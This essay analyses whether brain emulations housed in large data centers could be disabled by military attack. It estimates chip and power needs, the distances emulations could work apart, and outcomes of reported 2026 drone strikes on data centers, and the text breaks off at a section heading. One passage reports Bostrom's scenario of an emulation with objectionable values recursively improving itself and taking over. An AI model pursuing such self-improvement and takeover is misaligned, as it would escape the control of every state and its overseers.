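# The military vulnerability of brain emulations housed in data centers

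## What brain emulations are and why they might be a military target

A brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. An emulation could be run in many copies, perhaps faster than a living brain. A state that owned the first copies could set them to work on science and weapons at a pace its rivals could not match. The copies would also need large data centers that use a lot of electricity, and a rival could bomb or sabotage these centers or cut off their power. It is not known whether this vulnerability would offset the advantage in speed, and all the evidence is indirect.

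In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, the economist Robin Hanson described how to make a brain emulation. Neuroscientists would first scan one person's brain in fine spatial and chemical detail. For each type of brain cell, they would develop a mathematical model that maps incoming signals to outgoing signals and to changes inside the cell. They would then combine the scan and the models into one large program. If the scan and models are good enough, Hanson argued, the program must respond to any input as the original brain would, so with artificial eyes, ears and hands it could hold a conversation or do a job.

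Neither the scan nor the models are close to ready. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the connections between them. To see single synapses with an electron microscope, a laboratory would have to cut a dead brain into some 30 to 40 million slices and image every one. As of 2026, the most advanced simulation of a whole animal is BAAIWorm, a model of the roundworm *C. elegans*. It reproduces the worm's basic movements, but it cannot learn and does not copy any individual worm, even though biologists have had the animal's complete wiring diagram, or connectome, for nearly forty years. Researchers finished the connectome of an adult fruit fly in 2024 but can simulate only some of its circuits, and they have not yet completed a mouse connectome.

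Learning is the most serious gap in current models for anyone who wants a workforce of emulated scientists. Most models keep the strength of each synapse fixed, because nobody knows well enough how synapses change over hours and days. An emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories, so it would be of little use to a weapons laboratory that needs scientists to remember and build on their results.

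In an article published with the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, a survey of the field, Max Schons guessed that a first convincing mouse emulation would cost about one billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and that a first human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He called these figures optimistic and made them conditional on success with a brain of under a million neurons. He said costs could be ten times higher and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later. Many who follow both fields expect AI systems to do the same work sooner and far more cheaply. *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016), on the blog Slate Star Codex, argued against Hanson that AI would come first.

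### Copies, speed and the hope of a decisive lead

An emulation that isn't running is a file. Engineers can save a snapshot of its full state and load it onto any suitable machine. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes how the new emulation starts with exactly the memories and mental habits of the old one, then diverges as it has its own experiences. A country that trains one excellent emulated engineer can therefore build an emulation workforce of as many excellent engineers as it has computers to run them on.

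Speed depends on hardware too. Neurons work in milliseconds and electronics much faster, so a large enough computer might step through a brain's activity faster than the brain does. An emulation running at 5x experiences five hours in each hour of clock time. Hanson expects the cost of hardware to rise roughly in proportion to speed, from about a million times slower than a human to about a million times faster. On that assumption, the same machines could run 1,000 emulations at human speed or 200 at 5x, and either group would put in 1,000 researcher-years per calendar year. The faster group would do better on problems where each step has to wait for the one before. Hanson's typical worker runs at 1,000x, far beyond the roughly 5x that seems possible with current chips and networks.

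The argument that fast research could lead to power over other states goes back to a 2008 exchange between bloggers. In *Emulations Go Foom* (22 November 2008), Hanson thought the leading project would sell its emulated workers and might use the revenue to pull ahead, though regulators and customers could take months or years to accept such workers. Shulman (2008) replied in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* that a government would back the project or expropriate it under national security laws, then give it a large part of the country's server farms.

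Carl Shulman put the dynamics in terms of three quantities. Let *s* be the stock of knowledge about emulation design, in researcher-years; *h* the amount of computing hardware; and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h · e(s)

The feedback comes from *e*, because better designs let the same machines hold more researchers, who produce still better designs. Suppose, in the simplest case, that *e* rises in proportion to *s*, so that *e* = *as* for some constant *a*. Knowledge then grows exponentially and doubles every (ln 2)/(*ah*) years, so a state with ten times the hardware doubles its knowledge in a tenth of the time. If the easy improvements run out and *e* levels off, growth slows. Shulman accepted that returns would diminish but thought a government-sized *h* would far outweigh this, since it could support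 many millions of emulated researchers where a few thousand humans had worked before. That number depends on his assumption that an emulation costs less to run than a highly paid person earns.

Shulman's equation is also relevant to attacks, though he did not use it that way. The hardware *h* consists of physical machines, so an attacker who destroys half of them immediately halves the rate of research, but the knowledge *s* survives wherever someone has kept a copy.

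Two years later, Shulman (2010) applied this reasoning to military affairs in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. If emulations let an economy double every few weeks, the country that used them most freely could soon hold "a preponderance of economic and military power", and with a large enough lead it could disarm everyone else. A lead that lets its holder impose its will on all rivals is called a decisive strategic advantage.

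Hanson partly agrees. He told io9 that the few places quick to adopt emulations would soon dominate the world, but he attributes their lead less to research. He expects the economy to grow fast mainly because factories can make workers as quickly as other equipment; the speed of the emulations adds little to growth, and innovation matters less than it does today. He also doubts that emulations would fuse into one world-spanning power. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he objects that shared values are hard to maintain across large organizations, and that copies assigned to different jobs adapt to those jobs and become difficult to merge again. This objection counters Shulman's larger thesis, about vast groups of copies ready to sacrifice themselves for a common aim, but not the narrower one, since a state can win a research race with an ordinary workforce that it pays and commands.

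According to Shulman, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was worried about a different danger, in which an emulation with objectionable values finds ways to raise its own intelligence, uses the gain to raise it further, and takes over. Such a takeover would concern every state, including the one that owned the emulation. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the subject of *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, treats emulation as one possible route to minds far beyond the human level.

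All of these arguments assume that the technology exists, and no observations support them. They explain why a state might hope for a decisive lead, and why its rivals might fear that lead enough to consider using force.

### Hanson's cities and the objection to them

The worry about vulnerability draws on the picture in *The Age of Em*, where Hanson expects most emulations to live in "a few dense hot cities" made of computer hardware. Emulations would gain from working near one another, as human workers do now, but they would avoid the traffic that limits human cities because they can meet in virtual reality without moving the machines they run on. Signal delay would still limit how far apart they could be. A virtual meeting works well when the delay is shorter than the participants' reaction time, and at 1,000 times human speed, a reaction time of a tenth of a second shrinks to a ten-thousandth.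 Light can make a round trip between points 15 kilometers apart in that time, which matches the greatest distance Hanson gives between emulations at that speed.

Such a city would look like one enormous computer room. Cooling pipes would fill about half its volume, and might carry ice slurry in and near-boiling water out. The densest and newest hardware would stand at the center, along with many of the faster emulations. Builders would assemble everything quickly from modular units that wear out sooner and withstand earthquakes less well than today's buildings. Hanson lists cities that are not dense enough among the likely market failures of this world. He bases the design on economics, and a planner who expected air raids would want nearly the opposite.

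Hanson thinks that big cities suggest fewer small wars and more big ones. In his view, emulations' poverty makes war more likely, while their advanced subjective age makes it less likely. They need not fear death, but they would fear war's destruction. His discussion of security, however, focuses on theft. Someone who steals a copy of a mind can torture it for secrets or put it to work against the original, so emulations guard their files closely. Protecting against theft conflicts with protecting against bombs, because each backup stored in another place gives a thief another copy to steal.

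Seth Baum, then executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, raised the objection about bombs the year the book appeared, in Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* He wrote that a population gathered in a few giant cities would be "extremely vulnerable in war", because a few big bombs could wipe it out. He added that fast minds might solve old problems such as global warming and nuclear weapons, but that this new risk could outweigh the benefit, and he called the calculus "murky".

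Baum raised the point in passing and gave no figures. He was asking whether civilization would be safer in the hands of emulations, so he was mainly concerned with the death of the whole emulation population. For a state in a race with a rival, even an outage would be a disaster if it stopped the emulations from working for long enough to lose the lead.

In another respect, the military case is harder to make than Baum's sentence suggests, because an emulation's saved snapshots can survive the destruction of the computer it runs on. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of subjective time. Shulman imagines a war in which one power destroys another with a first strike and loses 90 percent of its own emulations to the retaliation. He argues that for a society of copies willing to be deleted, this would be no worse than everyday business, since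 it could rapidly replace the lost emulations as it built new hardware from the spoils of war. His example assumes that the first strike wins the war and leaves nobody to bomb the new factories, and he doesn't estimate how long rebuilding would take. Even if the emulations were backed up minutes before an attack, replacing their computers may take months or years.

Baum later questioned whether emulations would be as concentrated as his objection requires. In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, a review of the same book, Baum (2017) noted that Hanson's source for claiming that emulations would still benefit economically from crowding together was a press article on Amazon's large data centers. Baum agreed that emulation cities may well be large for similar reasons, but said this does not necessarily follow from the size of Amazon's centers. If emulations can work from many scattered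 places, a few bombs will not be enough.

### The argument in five premises

When the target is a single state's workforce and the damage is lost time, the argument that brain emulations are vulnerable requires five premises to be true.

1. *Useful emulations need a great deal of hardware.* Current estimates run to tens of thousands of AI chips for a single emulation at about human speed. The evidence here is arithmetic: how many synapses a simulation must keep in memory, how often it must update them, and how much a chip can hold. A method that compressed an emulation without spoiling its skills would weaken the premise.

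2. *The hardware sits in a few large, fixed sites that a rival can find.* A site is one data center or campus, with its own buildings, power supply and cooling. The size and location of today's AI data centers bear on this, and so does signal delay. Hanson's 15 kilometers applies at 1,000x, and slower emulations could work together over much greater distances.

3. *A rival can disable those sites, directly or through their supplies.* Data centers came under attack in 2026, and accidents have shut down others. There is also a long record of wartime bombing and sabotage against factories and power stations. What counts in each case is which part failed, for how long, and at what cost.

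4. *Backups and spare capacity cannot restore the work in time.* Spare capacity means idle or lower-priority hardware at other sites on which the state could restart interrupted emulations. The relevant facts are how often operators save snapshots and where they keep them, how much other hardware a government could commandeer, and how long manufacturers take to replace chips and electrical equipment. The recovery time runs from the attack until the lost work capacity is running again, there or elsewhere.

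5. *Protection and dispersal fail, or cost too much speed.* A state can harden a site with walls, burial or screens, defend it against aircraft and missiles, or threaten to retaliate. It can also disperse the workforce over so many sites that no single loss is decisive. Evidence comes from the price and record of bunkers and air defenses, from the wartime dispersal of industry, and from measurements of how much computers slow down when they have to cooperate over long distances.

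The conclusion drawn from these premises is that the vulnerability offsets the speed advantage. How much it does so depends on the size of the lead and the timing of the attack. A workforce that does ten times its rival's research can withstand a longer interruption than one that does twice as much, and an interruption early in the race, before the leader has turned its discoveries into weapons, may do more harm than a longer one afterwards. The premises also establish only that a rival could attack. To decide to do so, its leaders would have to believe that the lead was real and that waiting was more dangerous than war.

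## How many emulations one site would hold, and how far apart they could be

Whether a few bombs could stop an emulation workforce depends on how much hardware each emulation needs and whether the emulations must be close together. Public figures for the size of the brain, the memory of a chip and the power supply of the largest data centers allow rough estimates of both. But these estimates assume 2026 chips, and a human emulation may not arrive before the late 2040s, so the estimates are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting how many emulations a future campus will hold.

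### What one emulation needs

*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware needed to run two simplified models of a human brain. The simpler model treats each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when they cross a threshold. The more detailed model divides each neuron into five compartments, simulates the electrical currents in each, and lets synapses weaken or strengthen for a few seconds with use. This second model is the more plausible basis for a working mind, and its hardware requirements are as follows.

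1. *Arithmetic.* The program updates every neuron and every synapse each 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times per simulated second. For 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses this comes to about 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, 98 percent of them for synapses. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, manages about 6.7 × 10^13 on irregular work of this kind, so the job would take some 209,000 chips.

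2. *Traffic.* Each synapse takes up 16 bytes. To read all of them 10,000 times a second, the chips would have to move 27 billion gigabytes per second. That would take nine million H100s, or 900,000 if a clever layout avoided nine-tenths of the traffic.

3. *Skipping idle synapses.* Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so more than 99.9 percent of those synapse updates compute that nothing happened. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike, the brief pulse by which neurons signal, arrives there. Delivering spikes between chips wastes part of the gain, but the method should still cut the total arithmetic by a factor of 10 to 50, and it removes the traffic problem.

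4. *Learning.* Neither model can form lasting memories. Adding rules for long-term change roughly doubles what the program must store for each synapse, which brings the total to about 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Storing some of the numbers less precisely brings it back down to about 3.5.

5. *Memory.* An idle synapse needs no arithmetic, but it still needs a place in fast memory because a spike may reach it at any moment. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 3.5 petabytes fill about 44,000 of them.

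Working estimates for one emulation run from 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100 chip, with 20,000 as the central figure. Storing all the synapses would take 3.5 petabytes, and only the top of that range has room for nearly all of them. Twenty thousand chips hold 1.6 petabytes, so engineers would have to delete more than half of the data, and with 10,000 chips more than three-quarters. They would drop the weakest synapses, which may contribute little, but nobody has shown on a detailed brain model that the person would survive this. If the variables for learning turn out to need full precision, the total rises to 4.5 petabytes, which would require 56,000 chips. The central figure is therefore somewhat optimistic, even if the model is good enough.

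Zanichelli and colleagues reached a similar order of magnitude with a rougher estimate. They thought their richer model would need a cluster close in capability to the AI company xAI's Colossus site, which then had about 100,000 H100s. They rated those chips at their peak speed for the dense arithmetic of AI training, which brain simulation can't exploit, and they left out long-term learning. They agree that memory and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than raw arithmetic does. The American supercomputer El Capitan, which they mention, has over 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the whole state of one emulation with nothing deleted.

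They are far less sure how much biological detail an emulation needs. A 2008 roadmap estimated that an emulation would take between 10^15 and 10^30 operations per second, and they do not claim to have narrowed that range. Some neurons might need hundreds of compartments instead of five. With 500 compartments, the neurons alone would take about 3 × 10^19 operations per second, and skipping idle synapses would not reduce that figure, because the compartments change continuously. One emulation would then need around 230,000 chips, even at reduced precision.

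The largest simulations so far are about as large as a human brain, but they are far from being emulations. In 2024 a Chinese-led team ran 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 chips, at roughly 1/120 of real-time speed. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reported a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, run on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. To save memory, the program regenerated synapses from a formula each time it needed them. That works for a statistically typical brain built from MRI scans, but a particular person's memories presumably lie in synapses that no formula would reproduce, so an emulation has to store those synapses. The program also sustained only about 1 percent of its nodes' peak arithmetic speed, which fits the view that moving data, not calculation, limits how fast such simulations run.

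### Why the speedup stops near 5x

*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) describes memory and processing speed as the two main challenges, and they interact. All the chips running one emulation have to finish each step of 0.1 simulated milliseconds and exchange spikes before any of them starts the next. At human speed, they have 100 microseconds to do this. If 20,000 chips share the work, each simulates 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At 5x human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for synapses and communication. At 10x, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the neuron updates.

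Adding chips would speed up the arithmetic but not the communication between machines. At 100x speed, a step lasts one microsecond, and Feng and colleagues measured 1.07 microseconds for a single hop across LineShine's network. Hanson's typical worker, running at 1,000x, would need about 2.3 million H100s just to update its neurons, and these would draw over three gigawatts.

The 5x ceiling is theoretical, and the human-scale run of 2024 would have had to go 600 times faster to reach it. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* that simulations substantially faster than real time are still hard to achieve on conventional many-core machines, because communication and memory access slow them down. They are trying commercial chips that have a large amount of memory on the same silicon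 as the processors. This memory is quick to reach but takes up a lot of silicon, so using it to run a whole brain faster would probably require far more chips and a bigger site.

Hanson's rule that cost rises in proportion to speed does not hold at low speeds on memory-bound hardware. An emulation at 1x needs as many chips as one at 5x, so its owner has no reason to run it slowly. At two dollars per chip-hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. An emulation running at 5x does five hours of work in that time, so each hour of its work costs $8,000. At these prices, an emulation would cost far more to run than a highly paid person earns, contrary to Shulman's assumption.

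### From chips to gigawatts

A chip in a data center also needs power for its server and for cooling. OODA Loop's *xAI’s Colossus 2* gives roughly 230,000 chips and 300 megawatts for the older Colossus site, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, give 150,000 megawatts for a training cluster of 100,000 chips. They must mean 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. About 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, seems a fair estimate.

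At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, one emulation on 20,000 chips draws 28 megawatts. The table also includes two cases that need much less power. The last two columns are calculated from the 1.4-kilowatt figure, not taken from published estimates. The gigawatt is the total power supply of a campus, including power for cooling.

| Case | Chips per emulation | Power per emulation | Emulations per gigawatt |
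|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse by synapse, central figure | 20,000 | 28 MW | about 36 |
| Strongly compressed | 100 | 140 kW | about 7,000 |
| Single chip | 1 | 1.4 kW | about 700,000 |

Across the range from 40,000 down to 10,000 chips, the first row would run from 18 to 71 emulations per gigawatt.

The single-chip case comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated in 2020 how much computation it would take to match the human brain. His central figure was 10^15 operations per second, about what one H100 can do at its peak. That peak again applies only to dense AI arithmetic. A brain simulation's work is irregular, and it would take between eight and fifteen chips to run it at that speed.

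The memory problem is much worse. A single H100 holding 170 trillion synapses would have one bit for every 270 of them, not enough even to record which ones exist. A hundred chips would have less than half a bit per synapse. Storing each synapse in one byte would take about 2,100 chips, or three megawatts, so a gigawatt would support some 340 emulations. Simple compression is unlikely to get far below one byte per synapse if the program keeps every synapse.

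Both of the rows that assume less hardware therefore require engineers to train a compact neural network to behave as the full emulation does, rather than just shrink the emulation's file. AI developers call this technique distillation. Carlsmith's figure gives some reason for hope, since it concerns the brain's abilities and not the wiring of one individual. A distilled copy might well match a person's responses over the next few seconds. For research, though, it would have to learn and change its mind over months as the original would, and nobody knows whether distillation can preserve that. To generate the training examples, a state might also have to run the full emulation through months or years of subjective time. The state would need the large machine first in any case, and an attacker could attack that machine to stop the project.

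### The sites of 2026

The research organization Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest in November as a campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, with 824. These figures count only computing hardware. With Epoch's usual allowance for cooling, a factor of 1.2 to 1.4, each site could hold 40 to 50 emulations at 28 megawatts apiece.

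Counting chips instead of watts gives a higher estimate, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, enough for 70 emulations. But Epoch defines an H100-equivalent by peak arithmetic, and memory limits an emulation before arithmetic does. The estimate of 70 is therefore right only if memory has increased as fast as speed in newer chips.

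A conventional data center of about 20 megawatts could not run even one emulation of this kind. Epoch AI counted 99 AI data centers with a combined power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling. They average about 206 megawatts, enough for seven emulations each, and together they could run about 730.

In August 2024 the largest site had 80,000 H100-equivalents, enough for four emulations, and Epoch AI found that the record has since doubled every seven months. Microsoft plans to finish a campus in Wisconsin in 2028 with 2,263 megawatts of computing hardware, which would be enough for about a hundred. Vogt and Kollars list proposals for sites of up to 11 gigawatts and argue that such campuses "concentrate enormous economic and military value into a handful of fixed sites". The largest, in Texas, could hold nearly 400 emulations if it is ever built to that size.

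Today's AI computing is spread across many sites. The three largest have about 18 percent of the power capacity of the 99 tracked sites. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch analysis, reports that the tracked sites had 5.2 million H100-equivalents in operation in March 2026, or 26 percent of the 20.2 million that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch looked for the biggest sites first, so the other three-quarters are probably mostly in smaller ones. Destroying Colossus 2 would remove at most 7 percent of the world's AI computing.

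Concentration by country is stronger. Most of the sites that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, even though it includes smaller ones abroad to balance the list. Its *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 has 1.4 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has about 100,000, enough for five emulations. A state that had to run its workforce of emulations on sites this size would need about 14 to match Colossus 2. An enemy would then have more targets, each holding fewer emulations.

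The targets would not be hard to find. Epoch locates data centers mostly through public sources, and it reports that about 80 percent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. When it does not know the number of chips, it can infer the power from the cooling equipment visible from above. A secret government site would file no public permits, but if it ran a few dozen emulations it would still have to get rid of a gigawatt of heat. But an emulation that needed only a hundred chips would give off no more heat than a couple of racks of AI hardware, so a state could hide many of them in ordinary buildings.

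### How far apart two emulations can work

Suppose that two emulations want to talk, and that they will put up with a pause of *t* subjective seconds between speaking and hearing the first reaction. At a speedup of *m*, that pause lasts *t*/*m* seconds of clock time, and the signal has to travel out and back within it. Light in optical fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers per second, so the greatest distance is

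D = 200,000 km/s × *t* / (2*m*)

If *t* is a tenth of a second, the maximum distance is 10,000 kilometers divided by the speedup. Emulations running at 5x could be 2,000 kilometers apart, roughly the distance from New York to Dallas. At 1,000x the limit is 10 kilometers. Hanson gives 15 kilometers for that speed, which follows from the same reasoning if light moves at its full speed instead of the two-thirds it reaches in glass. Real cables take detours and switches add delays, so the practical distances are somewhat shorter.

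Hanson applies the rule to a whole society. He expects speeds to cluster at levels about eight times apart, and thinks cities may divide into districts by speed. The level below 1,000x would be 125x, where the limit is 80 kilometers, and at the next level down the limit is 640 kilometers. The dense city in his book follows from his choice of 1,000x as the typical speed. If he had chosen 5x, signal delay would have given his emulations little reason to crowd together.

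How far apart emulations can be depends as much on the allowed lag of a tenth of a second as on the speedup. People manage to talk over satellite links with a lag of about half a second, and emulations at 5x who tolerated the same subjective lag could be 10,000 kilometers apart. Written work allows even longer delays. Colleagues at 1,000x who will wait one subjective minute for the first line of an answer can be 6,000 kilometers apart. Only quick back-and-forth, such as arguing at a whiteboard or working together on the same piece of code, requires the short distances.

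### Inside a single emulation

The chips that run one emulation must be closer together than two emulations that are talking to each other. If a spike sent in one step must arrive by the next, it has 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time to get there. Light in fiber covers 20 kilometers in that time at real-time speed, four kilometers at 5x, and 20 meters at 1,000x. If the chips spend over half of each step calculating, the limit at 5x falls below two kilometers. With this timing requirement, one emulation has to fit on a single campus, and a very fast one in a single room, which could not hold millions of today's chips.

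Nerve signals travel at only meters to tens of meters per second, so a spike can take several milliseconds to get from one brain region to another. Feng and colleagues' program, CerebroSim, uses this delay. It first sends the spikes that are due at once, then sends the later ones during idle moments, and every neuron still receives each spike at the correct step. In their model the average delay was 75.7 steps and the longest was 354. If a step lasts the usual 0.1 milliseconds, the average delay is about 7.6 milliseconds, and the machines can be proportionally farther apart.

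| Speedup | Two emulations in conversation | Chips that exchange spikes every step | Chips linked by an average nerve delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 10,000 km | 20 km | 1,500 km |
| 5x | 2,000 km | 4 km | 300 km |
| 100x | 100 km | 200 m | 15 km |
| 1,000x | 10 km | 20 m | 1.5 km |

The last column is an average, and the shortest delay in the model was a single step. Neurons linked by such short delays have to stay together. An engineer who wanted to spread one emulation over two buildings would cut the brain where the pathways are long, perhaps between its two halves, and check that no link with a short delay crossed the cut. The amount of data need not be an obstacle. If every neuron fires once a second and each spike takes five bytes to label, the whole brain produces about 430 gigabytes per second. At 5x this is 17 terabits per second, which is the combined capacity of the network links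 of eleven LineShine nodes.

Feng and colleagues used these delays inside one supercomputer, and spreading a brain over two cities would be a much bigger step. It also wouldn't protect the emulation, because an attacker could stop the whole thing by destroying either half or cutting the fiber between them. A state that wants to survive attacks would do better to keep each emulation at a single site and spread its emulations across many sites.

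### What would force the workforce together

Each emulation needs 28 megawatts, so emulations can run only on large campuses that a rival can find and count. A one-gigawatt campus holds about 36, so a workforce of several hundred would have to spread over ten or more campuses of that size. Emulations running at five times human speed could still hold meetings between campuses 2,000 kilometers apart. A rival would have perhaps ten to thirty major targets, which is a lot for a surprise attack but few for a wartime bombing campaign.

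If emulations came to need only a hundred chips each, an owner could house 7,000 on one campus or spread them across fifty ordinary 20-megawatt data centers. The campus would offer cheap power and be simple to guard. An owner who feared bombing would have reason to spread them out, though this would make them somewhat harder to coordinate.

Emulations would have to be close together only if they ran very fast and needed to talk to each other. A team that runs at 1,000x and talks constantly would have to fit within about 10 kilometers. A team working on a different problem could be on another continent and send its results in writing. Most large research programs divide into such teams, so even at Hanson's speeds a whole national workforce would not be within reach of one bomb, unless its work could not be divided or its owner had chosen to build in one place for other reasons.

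## What happened when data centers were attacked in 2026

To stop a workforce of several hundred emulations, a rival would have to disable ten or more large campuses. Before 2026, there was almost no wartime evidence of how much force it takes to disable even one data center, or how long it takes to get one running again. Hackers had broken into many, but Fortune (2026) described Iran's drone strikes on Amazon sites in March as apparently the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict. By 17 October, NBC News had counted at least 27 attacks during the year, including US and Israeli strikes on sites in Iran. The table lists the best-documented cases and some that rest mainly on an attacker's claim.

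| Date | Target | Weapon | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two Amazon sites, UAE | Drones | Fire, loss of power; service still down in September | Amazon |
| 1–2 March | Amazon site, Bahrain | Drone, near miss | Loss of power | Amazon |
| 11 March | Bank Sepah, Tehran | Missile, apparently US or Israeli | Unknown | Press report |
| 1 April | Amazon site, Bahrain | Drone | Amazon's whole Bahrain service failed that month | Press report of the strike; Amazon on the failure |
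| 2 April | Oracle site, Dubai | Unclear | None confirmed | Iranian claim, which Dubai denies |
| 21 July | Amazon site, Bahrain | Cruise missiles | Service already down | Iranian claim; CNN later reported a strike |
| 23 September | MiroHost, Kyiv | Unclear | Site destroyed; about 1 client in 20 affected | MiroHost |
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | Drones | Fire, complete shutdown | Yandex |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | Drones | Partial damage | Yandex |
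| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | Drones | Complete shutdown | Yandex |
| 14 October | Sberbank, Saratov region | Drones | No effect on operations, according to Sberbank | Sberbank |

### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

"Objects" hit an Amazon data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) at about 4:30 p.m. Dubai time on 1 March and started a fire, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AWS Units in Bahrain, UAE Face Connectivity Issues Says Report* (2026), which relays Reuters. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* instead puts the strikes before dawn. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a time-stamped copy of Amazon's notices, records the first errors in Bahrain at 05:56 UTC on 2 March, followed by a loss of power. Amazon soon confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its UAE facilities and that another had come down close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage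 it. Kommersant's *Новый метод войны* identifies the drones as Shahed 136s.

Amazon reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. It did not say how many servers were destroyed. Banks, payment services, delivery apps and business software failed across the region.

Amazon had designed its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), to survive the loss of a building. According to Fortune, the company groups its data centers into 39 regions, each with at least three availability zones. Each zone consists of one or more data centers and is physically separate from the others, so a fire or flood in one should not reach the next. The zones in a region all lie within 100 kilometers of each other, which keeps the delay between them short. A customer who runs the same service in several zones should barely notice when one fails.

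The design protects against losing one zone, but not two. If three zones share the work equally and any two must be able to carry all of it, each needs capacity for half the total and normally runs two-thirds full. If two zones fail, the last one can carry only half the work. Accidents would rarely cause this. If each zone had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in any given week, and the failures were independent, two would fail in the same week about once in 6,000 years. But an enemy who attacks one zone is likely to attack another, so failures caused by attacks are not independent.

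In the UAE, the drones disabled two of the three zones. The third kept running, but some of its services failed because they relied on the other two, and Amazon had to limit how many new virtual machines customers could start. Customers could save and retrieve new files, but they could not retrieve many files saved before the strikes. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, says standard cloud redundancy failed because several sites were damaged at once.

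After the first zone in Amazon's Bahrain region failed in March, the other two continued to work, as designed. According to Georgia Tech, the Financial Times reported another drone strike on an Amazon site there on 1 April. Amazon confirmed that it lost a second zone that month and that the whole region then became unavailable. On 6 May MongoDB, which runs its customers' databases on Amazon's machines, wrote in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that work in Bahrain had stopped and that customers could not move it elsewhere.

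Emulations running at 5x would not need the 100-kilometer limit. They could hold conversations across 2,000 kilometers, so their owner could put backup sites much farther apart than Amazon does. However, distance alone would not have protected Amazon, since Iran hit sites in two countries within about a day.

### How long the repairs took

Amazon's estimates of the repair time kept growing. On 2 March it expected to restore the damaged zone in Bahrain in "many hours". Later that day it raised the estimate to at least a day, because engineers had to repair the building, cooling and power systems and make sure that staff could work there safely. By 30 April it expected to need several months to restore normal operations in Bahrain and the UAE. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* reported 37 disrupted services in the UAE that week. Amazon had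 stopped billing customers there.

The sites in both countries were still offline on 15 September, six and a half months after the first strike, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Amazon announced the same day that it could not recover some of the data, according to Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026). Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, which copies Amazon's status notices, reports that Amazon could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones, or only in Bahrain. Amazon was still trying to recover resources in the other two UAE zones, including the one that had run normally in March. Most customers had meanwhile resumed work in other regions, using backups or accessible copies of their data.

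Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so the whole region will probably be down for at least eight months. It is hard to tell how much of this delay was unavoidable. Fighting resumed in July, most customers had left, and Amazon had little reason to install expensive servers where Iran could hit them again. A government in a research race would be in more of a hurry and might accept that risk, but its repaired buildings would face the same danger of a second strike.

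Iran made its strongest claim on 21 July, when its Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, in retaliation for a US strike on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for this the next day. Nobody could check the claim by looking for an outage, because Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for months. In August a CNN report, which appears in Spanish in WTOP News' *Los centros de datos de IA se han convertido en blancos fáciles* (2026), treated the strike as fact and described satellite images of extensive damage to the site. Some or all of that damage could date from the spring. Amazon declined to comment.

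Iran's claim to have struck Oracle is less well supported. Iranian media reported a strike on the company's data center in Dubai on 2 April, but the Dubai authorities denied it, according to Kommersant.

There is even less information about the attacks on data centers in Iran. A missile hit a data center of the state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran on 11 March. Pulse's *The Iran War Is Bringing a New Target Into Focus* cites the nonprofit Holistic Resilience, which found that US and Israeli strikes had hit at least two data centers in the city. Without figures for damage or repair time, we can learn little from these attacks about how quickly a data center can recover.

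### What Iran was trying to do

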